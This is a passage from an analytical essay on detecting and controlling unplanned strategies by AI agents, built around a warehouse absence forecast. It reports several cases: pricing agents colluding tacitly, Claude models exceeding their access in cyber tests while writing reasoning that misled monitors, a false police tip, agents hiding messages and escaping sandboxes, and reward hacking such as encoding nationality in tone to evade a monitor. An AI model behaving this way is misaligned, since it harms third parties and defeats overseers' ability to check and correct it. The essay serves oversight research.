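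Fish and colleagues also examined the agents' notes, because high prices could have meant only that the agents were bad at finding the competitive price. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent continue. It then charged substantially more. When they inserted a plan to undercut the rival instead, it charged less.

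The result also held when different algorithms competed against each other, when demand varied randomly, and with a newer model, GPT-5.2. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which language models decided how much of several goods to produce and divided the market between themselves, again without communicating directly. All these markets are much simpler than real ones, where new competitors can arrive and customers can bargain. But the obstacle that once made the danger seem remote is gone, and airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

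The law does not yet deal adequately with these agents. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who have no wish to collude and who ask the model beforehand whether it would. When the researchers put that question to GPT-4, the answer was no. If several such merchants then used it, customers could pay collusive prices without any agreement between the merchants. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that such cases could be very difficult to prosecute, because the firms may not know what strategy their software has learned.

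In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, said that a company can't claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. However, the Sherman Act still requires an agreement, and a speech doesn't change that. A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues introduced in 2024 would have presumed an agreement when competitors share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. But it probably wouldn't have covered the agents in these experiments, which had no information about their rivals except their prices.

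### Is it enough that the firm is responsible?

One view is that existing law is sufficient because a firm answers for whatever its agents do, so legislators don't need to foresee each strategy. The ICO says developers and deployers may not fully control an agent's behaviour, but they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The GDPR already applies to the badge log whether a manager or an agent thought of using it, and the prospect of a fine gives the company a reason to set limits in advance. A separate rule for agents could be harmful if it encouraged firms to treat an agent's conduct as not their own.

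This is a good answer to the question of who should pay, but its critics can reply that holding a company responsible afterwards doesn't ensure that anyone decides beforehand whether the data should be combined. If a regulator fines the warehouse company two years later, nobody will have considered during those two years whether a security log should be used to help predict illness. The workers couldn't object to a use they didn't know about, and a regulator may never hear of it. In the pricing case, the firm may not even have broken a law.

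The GDPR and the ICO both require a decision before personal data is used for a new purpose. But a company may not notice that its agent has adopted a new purpose, and so may believe it has nothing to assess. The US matching law is less exposed to this problem because two agencies must sign an agreement before the records move, so the decision doesn't depend on anyone noticing what an agent has done with them. Extending that approach to every company would require an agreement for each useful comparison, however harmless, and would do nothing about an agent that already has both files.

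## How would anyone notice an unplanned strategy?

Companies usually monitor a forecasting system's error and investigate when it rises. The warehouse agent's error falls when it starts using the mismatch between exit times and shifts, so this monitoring never triggers an investigation.

The company could add an alarm for unexplained improvements. With the figures used earlier, the expected error falls from 0.0702 to 0.0586, a drop of about 0.012. If absences are independent of each other, the average error across 200 workers has a day-to-day standard deviation of about 0.016, which is too large for the drop to show on a single day. Averaged over 20 working days, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0036, and the drop would stand out. The company could cut the wait to about a week by running the old roster-only forecast alongside the agent's and comparing their errors on the same workers.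 An unusual day affects both forecasts, so the comparison removes much of the random variation.

The drawback is that the company asked for improvement, so the alarm would also go off when the agent improved by learning something unremarkable, such as that absences rise on Mondays. Someone would still have to find out what had changed.

### A log of the sources read

The easiest check is to look at which sources the agent read and when, which is already in any record of its execution path. If that record is complete and the agent keeps no memory between tasks, a reviewer can rule out every source the agent didn't read.

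A log of which sources the agent opened can't show what it did with them. If the warehouse agent had read both files every evening since its first day, the log would look the same before and after the agent discovered the mismatch. If an agent opens all 40 of the company's sources each evening, the log can't show which of the 780 possible pairs it compared, if any. Logging the agent's database queries and programs as well would reveal comparisons made with them, but not comparisons made inside a neural network.

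### Removing a source

A removal test takes one source away and measures how much worse the forecasts become. The agent must have a chance to adapt, for instance by retraining, or the test will exaggerate how much the source matters. For example, shuffling exit times among workers on the same shift raises the error by twice as much as doing without the badge log.

The table gives the expected error for each of the four possible sets of inputs. The first column of figures is for the warehouse, where the first source is the roster and the second is the badge log. The other two columns are invented for comparison.

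| Sources available | Warehouse | Two separate clues | Two copies of one clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0586 | 0.0586 | 0.0586 |
| First only | 0.0702 | 0.0702 | 0.0586 |
| Second only | 0.0702 | 0.0702 | 0.0586 |
| Neither | 0.0702 | 0.0819 | 0.0702 |

The whole gain disappears if the warehouse agent loses either the badge log or the roster. Each file therefore looks responsible for all of the improvement, and their shares add up to 200%. A manager who tested only the badge log might conclude that exit times alone predict absence.

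The two removals can't correct this impression, because they give exactly the same results when each source contributes a separate clue. What distinguishes the two cases is the run with neither source. The calculation is

error(first only) + error(second only) − error(both) − error(neither).

It is about 0.012 in the warehouse (indicating synergy), zero for the separate clues, and about −0.012 for two copies of one clue. Like interaction information, it is a net figure, so zero could also mean that synergy and redundancy cancel out.

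Duplicated clues are more worrying for a reviewer. Suppose everyone drives to work and the agent can read the car park's departure times as well as the roster and the badge log. Removing the badge log then wouldn't affect the agent's performance, because the agent could use the departure times instead. The reviewer might report that the agent doesn't use security data when it uses the badge log every evening.

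Testing every set of inputs soon becomes impractical, since even ten sources have 1,024 possible sets. With 40 sources, running the system with no sources, each source alone and each pair would take 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 runs. That is manageable for a small forecasting model, but takes far more time for an agent that works for hours on each task. These runs could also miss a pattern that needs three sources.

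### Dividing the credit for one forecast

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. A popular one uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction that each input makes.

For a worker on the late shift who leaves early, the agent forecasts a 40% chance of absence, compared with 7.6% for workers in general. If the exit time is added first, the forecast stays at 7.6%, then rises by 32.4 percentage points when the shift is added. If the shift is added first, the whole increase comes from the exit time. Each input's contribution, averaged over the two orders, is therefore 16.2 points.

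This avoids the 200% problem but hides the synergy, because a late shift and an early exit would also get 16.2 points of credit each if they had separately raised the forecast by that amount.

For someone on the early shift who leaves at the same time, the forecast is 4%, and each input contributes −1.8 points. The same exit time raises one forecast and lowers the other, so the agent must be combining it with the shift. Averaging the contributions would hide this again, because among people who leave early, exit time contributes +16.2 points for one in ten and −1.8 for the rest, which averages to zero.

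### Tracing data to the output

The labels used in information-flow control can also help detect an unplanned strategy. When the agent works through ordinary database queries and programs, the labels can show which forecasts came from calculations that used exit times. They are little help with a language model, because every output has to carry the labels of all the model's inputs.

As a cruder substitute, the company could add test records for two invented workers to both files, identical except that one leaves a late shift early. If the agent repeatedly forecasts 40% for one and 4% for the other, exit times are affecting its forecasts. The test doesn't require access to the agent's inner workings, but someone has to think of varying the exit time.

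### Reading the agent's reasoning

A language-model agent often writes out its reasoning as it works, so a person reading the warehouse agent's reasoning might find a sentence about comparing exit times with shifts. Unlike the other tests, reading the reasoning doesn't require anyone to suspect the badge log beforehand, but it gives the reader access to any sensitive conclusions the agent has written down.

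It is hard to tell whether a model's written reasons are the ones that drove its actions. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic re-examined incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that everything they reached was simulated, because the models had written that it was. By September it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

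The new assessment tested the model's written reasons by experiment. Researchers restarted a run partway through, edited the evidence the model saw, and observed whether its actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. If that belief had been driving its actions, signs that the systems were real should have made it stop. Stronger signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

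Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its written assumption was a better guide to its behaviour than Mythos 5's had been.

A program that reads a model's reasoning can be misled in the same way as a person. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that read written reasoning after a run caught two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Questioning Mythos 5 afterwards was also unreliable, because it gave inconsistent answers and admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it no outside observer would see its reply.

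These experiments concern a model's stated beliefs about its situation, so they don't measure how often an agent uses a data source without mentioning it. They do suggest caution in assuming that an agent didn't use a source because it didn't mention it. If the warehouse agent writes that it compared badge times with shifts, the company has a good reason to investigate, but it should still run the removal test even if the agent never mentions the badge log.

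Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally trained on this reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Anthropic discovered the incidents behind the September assessment because OpenAI announced, on 21 July 2026, that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

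The search took about a day, but roughly three months passed before anyone ran it. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated review on only a sample of the records, after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% sample would have had only a 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

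Even the large search missed a set of runs. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

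Milder cases took longer to find. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions on real websites and servers, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), most of them came from the review that began in July. The reviewers first looked for more incidents as serious as the earlier ones, found none, and then looked for milder ones. Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of records reviewed, so nobody outside the company can work out how common such actions were.

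Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The spam label had kept it from investigators, and is probably also why nobody asked where it had come from.

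The model was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report as saying that the instructions prohibited several things, including logging in and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions in the warehouse case had a similar gap. But anyone who read the record of this run would have recognised the false police tip as a problem.

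The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own tests much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned activity by agents in 10 of 122 test runs, between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team began checking within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The discovery was partly luck, because the alert came from general network monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the test. If the agents had used only ordinary web connections, they might not have triggered that alert.

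People can also interfere with a strategy without noticing it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that agents in OpenAI's test systems found a way to leave messages for later agents, part of a pattern of unplanned activity that lasted for weeks. Staff dealing with a server outage unknowingly deleted the messages. The agents had another channel within two days, and researchers discovered both channels only when they later analysed the agents' activity.

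Strange output can reveal a strategy earlier. In February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking and discarded three days of training, returning to a version that hadn't yet learned the habit. But it also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer.

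### Looking for a method that breaks no rule

Nearly all of these cases involved agents that went beyond their task, which gave the searchers something to look for. Anthropic, for example, could search for web addresses in tests that should have had no internet access. The warehouse agent, by contrast, opens two permitted files and issues a forecast, as it does every evening. The workers can't complain about a use of their data that they don't know about.

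The dates above may also give too favourable a picture, since they cover only strategies that somebody eventually found. The dates come from organisations that keep detailed records of what their agents do. One had an AI model review millions of those records, while a warehouse company might keep only the forecasts.

A person or another model could review full records, if they were kept, but would need to know more than which files the agent may open. A list of who supplied each source, and for what purpose, would let the reviewer flag the use of a building security log in a staffing forecast on the first evening. Without that list, the same record would look like competent analysis.

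## Can agents be held to approved strategies, and what does that cost?

By the time a company discovers an unplanned strategy, its agent has already used it. To prevent that, the company can take data away from the agent, change what training rewards, make the agent cautious about anything its instructions don't cover, or require it to ask before using a new method. Each option would have a drawback for the warehouse company, and only requiring the agent to ask makes the result depend on what the company wants.

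### Taking the data away

If the company removes the badge log, it loses the agent's whole improvement, a reduction of about 0.0117 in expected error. This makes only a small difference to the operations manager, who needs to know how many replacements to call in. If absences are independent, the total for 200 workers typically differs from the forecast by √(200 × 0.0702) ≈ 3.7 workers without the badge log and √(200 × 0.0586) ≈ 3.4 with it. The company might reasonably decide that an improvement of about a third of a worker doesn't justify using security data.

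The argument for removing a source is that a policy provably can't respond to information that never reaches its decision. But Everitt and colleagues warn that a model can in effect regain access to a sensitive attribute through unexpected correlations with its remaining inputs. Removal also requires knowing which source to remove. Before the agent found the mismatch, the company could only have reduced the number of sources without knowing which one mattered. Keeping 10 of the 40 would have reduced the possible pairs from 780 to 45, but would have removed useful pairs along with troublesome ones.

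### Rewarding steps that an overseer can follow

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the training instead. Their method modifies reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, aᵢ the agent's action and r the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

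r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action can therefore earn credit for whatever it makes possible later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA removes the sum and favours the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

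Suppose opening the badge log is a separate step that lowers the agent's reward by 0.001 and lets it reduce its error by 0.0117 at the next step. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the opening with 0.0107. MONA credits it with −0.001 plus an overseer's approval, so the agent learns to open the log only if the overseer values this step at more than 0.001.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get an undesired high score. The warehouse combination has a similar structure, although nobody has decided that it is undesired.

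One of the three tests used invented loan applications and is close to the warehouse case. An agent running on Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. Both training methods used the same rewards.

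With ordinary training, the agent scored almost perfectly, and the monitor found practically nothing to penalise. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's decisions changed too. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it praised a Welsh teacher's low debts, although her expenses nearly equalled her income, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little money to spare. With MONA, the agent scored about 70%, the best possible score without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

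The loss of 30 percentage points comes from the rule against using nationality, and any training method that enforced the rule would have the same loss. The monitor's penalty mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject.

In another experiment, MONA improved the agent's code. The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The overseer rewarded correct tests without checking whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced easy tests and poor code that passed them. Code produced with MONA scored lower on the agent's own tests but higher on tests the agent hadn't seen. However, the researchers had to instruct the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise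 it had little room to improve.

The third test was a small grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reuses this game to test what happens when the approval comes from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer.

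| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, approval from a trained model (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath confirmed the first two rows from the original team's released data, without rerunning the experiments in full. The third row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings had only one run. The zero in that row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it. The 11.9% does suggest that useful approval is hard to produce.

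### What MONA leaves out

The method works only if approval does not depend on outcomes. *MONA* reports a further loan experiment in which a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on how well that decision scored. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

An overseer may also approve a plan because of the outcome they predict. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, raised an objection based on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer might approve a business plan because they foresee that it will make money, without seeing that it will do so dishonestly. Filan observed that the danger comes from partial understanding, since an overseer who foresaw nothing would have no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresaw everything would object. David Lindner, who worked on MONA,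 agreed that this could happen, for instance if a prediction market supplied the approval, but he thought it unlikely that a person would predict the result so well without seeing how it would come about.

In the warehouse, approval could go wrong even if the approver fully understood the strategy. The operations manager would see why comparing exit times with shifts might help, and would probably approve. But she would be judging whether the step was useful, and the head of security decides whether staffing may use security data. MONA would make it likely that somebody understood the strategy, but it wouldn't ensure that the head of security had approved this use of the data.

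MONA may not even achieve that if the agent already opens both files every evening. The agent could then compare them and issue the forecast in a single step, and it would receive its full reward for a lower error. The researchers acknowledge that MONA does not prevent reward hacking within one step. In the programming test, for example, some agents wrote code that simply listed the expected answers.

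A company can shorten the steps, but then its overseers have more to judge. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research agent, that might mean assessing its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

MONA allows an agent to surpass its overseer. The researchers prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. They still expected measured performance to fall in many cases, and in January 2025 they didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time.

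### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent could also be more careful about taking its instructions literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. Let w̃ be the stated objective, M the setting for which the designer wrote it, and w a candidate for the true objective. The agent calculates

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) P(w).

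The method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in the setting they have in mind. P(w̃ | w, M) is therefore proportional to exp(β v), where v is the score under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M, and β reflects how reliably the designer chooses such objectives.

In the paper's main example, a designer writes an objective for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. The objective would work equally well on grass and dirt whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so it provides no evidence about lava. A robot that plans for the worst plausible objective goes around the lava. The experiments used small grid worlds.

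Suppose the warehouse company wrote its objective when the agent had only the roster, and added the badge log later. Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance that the company doesn't mind security data being used for staffing, and a 20% chance that it minds as much as it would mind an extra 0.05 of error. The stated objective can't change these probabilities, because the question didn't arise when the agent had only the roster. On average, using the log is still worth 0.0117 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0017, so an agent that maximises the average would use it. In the worst case, using it is worth 0.0117 − 0.05 = −0.0383, so an agent that plans for the worst case would not. The company would then lose the whole gain, although there was an 80% chance that it wouldn't have minded.

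If the agent had both files from the start, the method would mislead it. The agent would take the stated objective as evidence that the designer consented to the comparison, because a designer who objected would have been less likely to choose an objective that led to it. In the warehouse, the designer hadn't thought of the comparison. The method protects against what was missing from the original setting, but not against what the designer overlooked there.

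### Choosing a good method instead of the best

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) limits how hard an agent optimises. A *quantilizer* begins with a base distribution B of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common they are in B. Ignoring an action that straddles the cut-off, its probability of choosing action a is

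Q(a) = B(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in B. So for any cost c that is never negative, even one that nobody has thought of,

E_Q[c] ≤ E_B[c]/q.

Suppose that one in a thousand methods a human forecaster might try would compare exit times with shifts, and that these methods have the lowest error. With q = 0.1, the agent would choose one of them 1% of the time, so its expected gain from the comparison would be about 0.0001 instead of 0.0117. If it chose again every evening, it would have a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of using the comparison at least once in 250 working days. The company should therefore have it choose a method once and keep it.

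The protection also depends on the comparison being rare in the base distribution, B. If B came from a language model that suggested the comparison one time in five, the same agent would choose it every time. *MONA* makes the related criticism that a suitable distribution and fraction are hard to choose. Filan guessed on AXRP that quantilizers would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner thought neither was clearly better, because designers can adjust either method towards safety or performance, and he wanted an experiment to compare them.

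### Letting the agent propose and people decide

The remaining approach is to have the agent ask for approval. Oswal and Cadeddu's software, for instance, refuses undefined actions and reports the attempts to an operator. Once the operator has defined an action, the company's policies can allow or forbid it.

The record of these attempts keeps one row for each type of action in each organisation, however often the agent tries it, because an agent that is refused may retry until it fills the record. It also stores the names of an action's parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

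Both features would cause problems in the warehouse. If the agent had to request an action called "forecast absences", with a parameter called "sources", the record would show the parameter's name but not its values, such as the roster and the badge log. Every other combination of sources would share the same row, and once an operator had defined the action, new combinations would no longer appear as undefined. The company would have to treat each combination as a separate type of action. A policy on the agent's path could then generate the request whenever the agent tried to open a second department's file.

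The request only alerts someone to the matter. The company could then run the new forecasts alongside the old ones for a month without acting on them, and check whether security staff edit the log the next morning. If the results held up, the head of security and the operations manager could agree a written scope. It might allow the agent to compare exit times with shifts at this warehouse for six months to forecast the total number of absences. It might also forbid lists of individuals and any disciplinary use. Oswal and Cadeddu's software keeps every version of a definition and links each recorded decision to the version in force at the time, so an auditor could later check what the company had approved.

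The approval service makes each action wait for a network request, a policy check and a saved record. Each agent needs an extra program to prove its identity, and the first agent a company connects needs several times as much code as an unsupervised one. If the service fails, every agent that depends on it stops.

The evidence for the approach is thin. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which built the software, and they say their paper is not an evaluation. The software runs only in a few private pilots. They also admit that one of its checking components verified nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready".

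The table compares the approaches under the two decisions the company might have made about the mismatch.

| Approach | If the company would have allowed it | If the company would have forbidden it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the badge log | Loses the gain | Prevents the use |
| MONA, with opening the log as a separate step | Keeps the gain if an overseer sees the merit | May still permit the use, for the same reason |
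| Inverse reward design, planning for the worst, with the log added later | Loses the gain | Prevents the use |
| Quantilizer, with q = 0.1 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1% chance of the gain | 1% chance of the use |
| Ask first | Gets the gain after a delay | Prevents the use, except in any testing |

### Would anyone have approved Move 37?

Holding agents to approved strategies might prevent real discoveries. *MONA* concedes that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to achieve with its method, because the move depended on foresight that surprised people. The paper considers this a reasonable trade-off for very capable systems whose strategies nobody can reliably judge.

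Filan, who follows computer Go closely, said on AXRP that he wasn't sure Move 37 was the best example of a move experts would reject. Lee Sedol thought hard about it and didn't treat it as a mistake. Commentators found it strange but began to see the point. A panel of experts might therefore have approved the move, although they probably wouldn't have rated it the best available. Filan thought some of the new opening moves found by Go programs would be harder to approve, because a person may see their merit only after playing out about ten more moves.

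He proposed an experiment to measure how much this limits performance. Researchers could train a Go program using approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, then see how far the first surpasses the second. Lindner expected that agents trained this way could greatly exceed their overseer's level, because judging an idea is easier than having it. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

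Another reply is that an agent can find a strategy without acting on it, so people can test the strategy before deciding whether to approve it. Dharna and colleagues describe this approach in science, where an AI system proposes surprising hypotheses or designs and researchers test which are credible. Some programs have designed experiments that scientists first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Similarly, a cautious Go team could have tried Move 37 in thousands of practice games before allowing it in a match.

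This reply relies on outcomes, which MONA deliberately keeps out of the approval. The two are compatible if the test uses a measure the agent wasn't optimising. A separate measure is unnecessary in Go, because winning is the real objective, but trials scored on points would never have exposed the problem with OpenAI's circling boat. The test results also shouldn't become a training reward, or the agent will learn to make proposals that do well in the test.

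Practice games harm nobody, but in the warehouse the agent can discover the mismatch only by comparing real workers' records. If the company is worried that supervisors might misuse a list of names, it can test the forecasts without showing them to supervisors. But the test itself would break a rule that security data should never leave the security department.

The company could deal with this by first letting the agent search for useful combinations in a copy of the records with codes in place of names, then deciding whether to use what the agent found. Allowing the search doesn't require anyone to foresee the mismatch, but someone does have to decide that workers' data may be searched for patterns.

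### When there is no time to ask

Review is a small burden in the warehouse because the company has to approve the method only once and can keep using the roster-only forecast until then. A month's delay adds 0.0117 of error per forecast. Delay matters much more if the agent has no acceptable method to fall back on, or if it forms a new plan for each task, as the agents that worked out the BrowseComp answers did.

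AlphaGo had no time during the match to wait for a committee to approve its moves. It could play without approval because the rules already defined which moves were allowed, and an unsound move could at worst lose a game. General permission in advance suits fast decisions when the limits are that clear and mistakes do so little harm. An agent that trades shares or answers customers could have similar freedom within a fixed budget or a list of reversible actions. In the warehouse, decisions don't need to be made that fast, and nobody has set the limits.

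### When there are more proposals than reviewers

If an agent asked about all 780 pairs of the company's sources and each review took half an hour, one person would need 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. A tired reviewer might start approving everything.

Testing could shorten the queue, since the company wouldn't need to review combinations that don't improve the forecast. Even if none of the pairs were useful, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 39 by chance. A second test on new data would leave about two. But accuracy tests don't measure whether a combination is acceptable. The pairs that best predict absence may also reveal the most about illness, so reviewers would still have to judge the most difficult cases.

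AI systems could help with the reviewing. In the comments on the researchers' post about *MONA*, one participant suggested that AI debaters could point out flaws in each step to a human judge. Another worried that an agent would learn to produce steps that looked good to the judges but achieved nothing. One reply was that an overseer who mistakenly approves a click on the wrong link can approve going back at the next step.

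That is reassuring for booking a restaurant, but a reviewer who wrongly approves a use of personal data may never see a sign of the mistake. Heath also points out that a trained overseer is only a proxy for human judgement, so an agent may learn to exploit the overseer's errors.

### When nobody understands the proposal

*MONA* allows the agent to explain its proposal before the overseer judges it, but warns that this may make single-step reward hacking more likely, since the agent then has an incentive to be persuasive. Consulting better forecasters is also risky. In the loan test, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to do well.

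A strategy can pass its tests without anyone learning what it relies on, as happened with the evolved radios and the hip-fracture model. Tests under other conditions might have exposed what either one relied on, but reviewers who don't understand a strategy will struggle to know which conditions to vary.

A company that doesn't understand a strategy can still govern it by limiting its inputs and the use of its results. The company can decide which sources a neural network may use, where and for how long it may run, and who may see its forecasts. These limits permit any strategy the network finds within them, so the company has to be willing to accept any use of the permitted files, including forecasts from which someone could guess who is ill.
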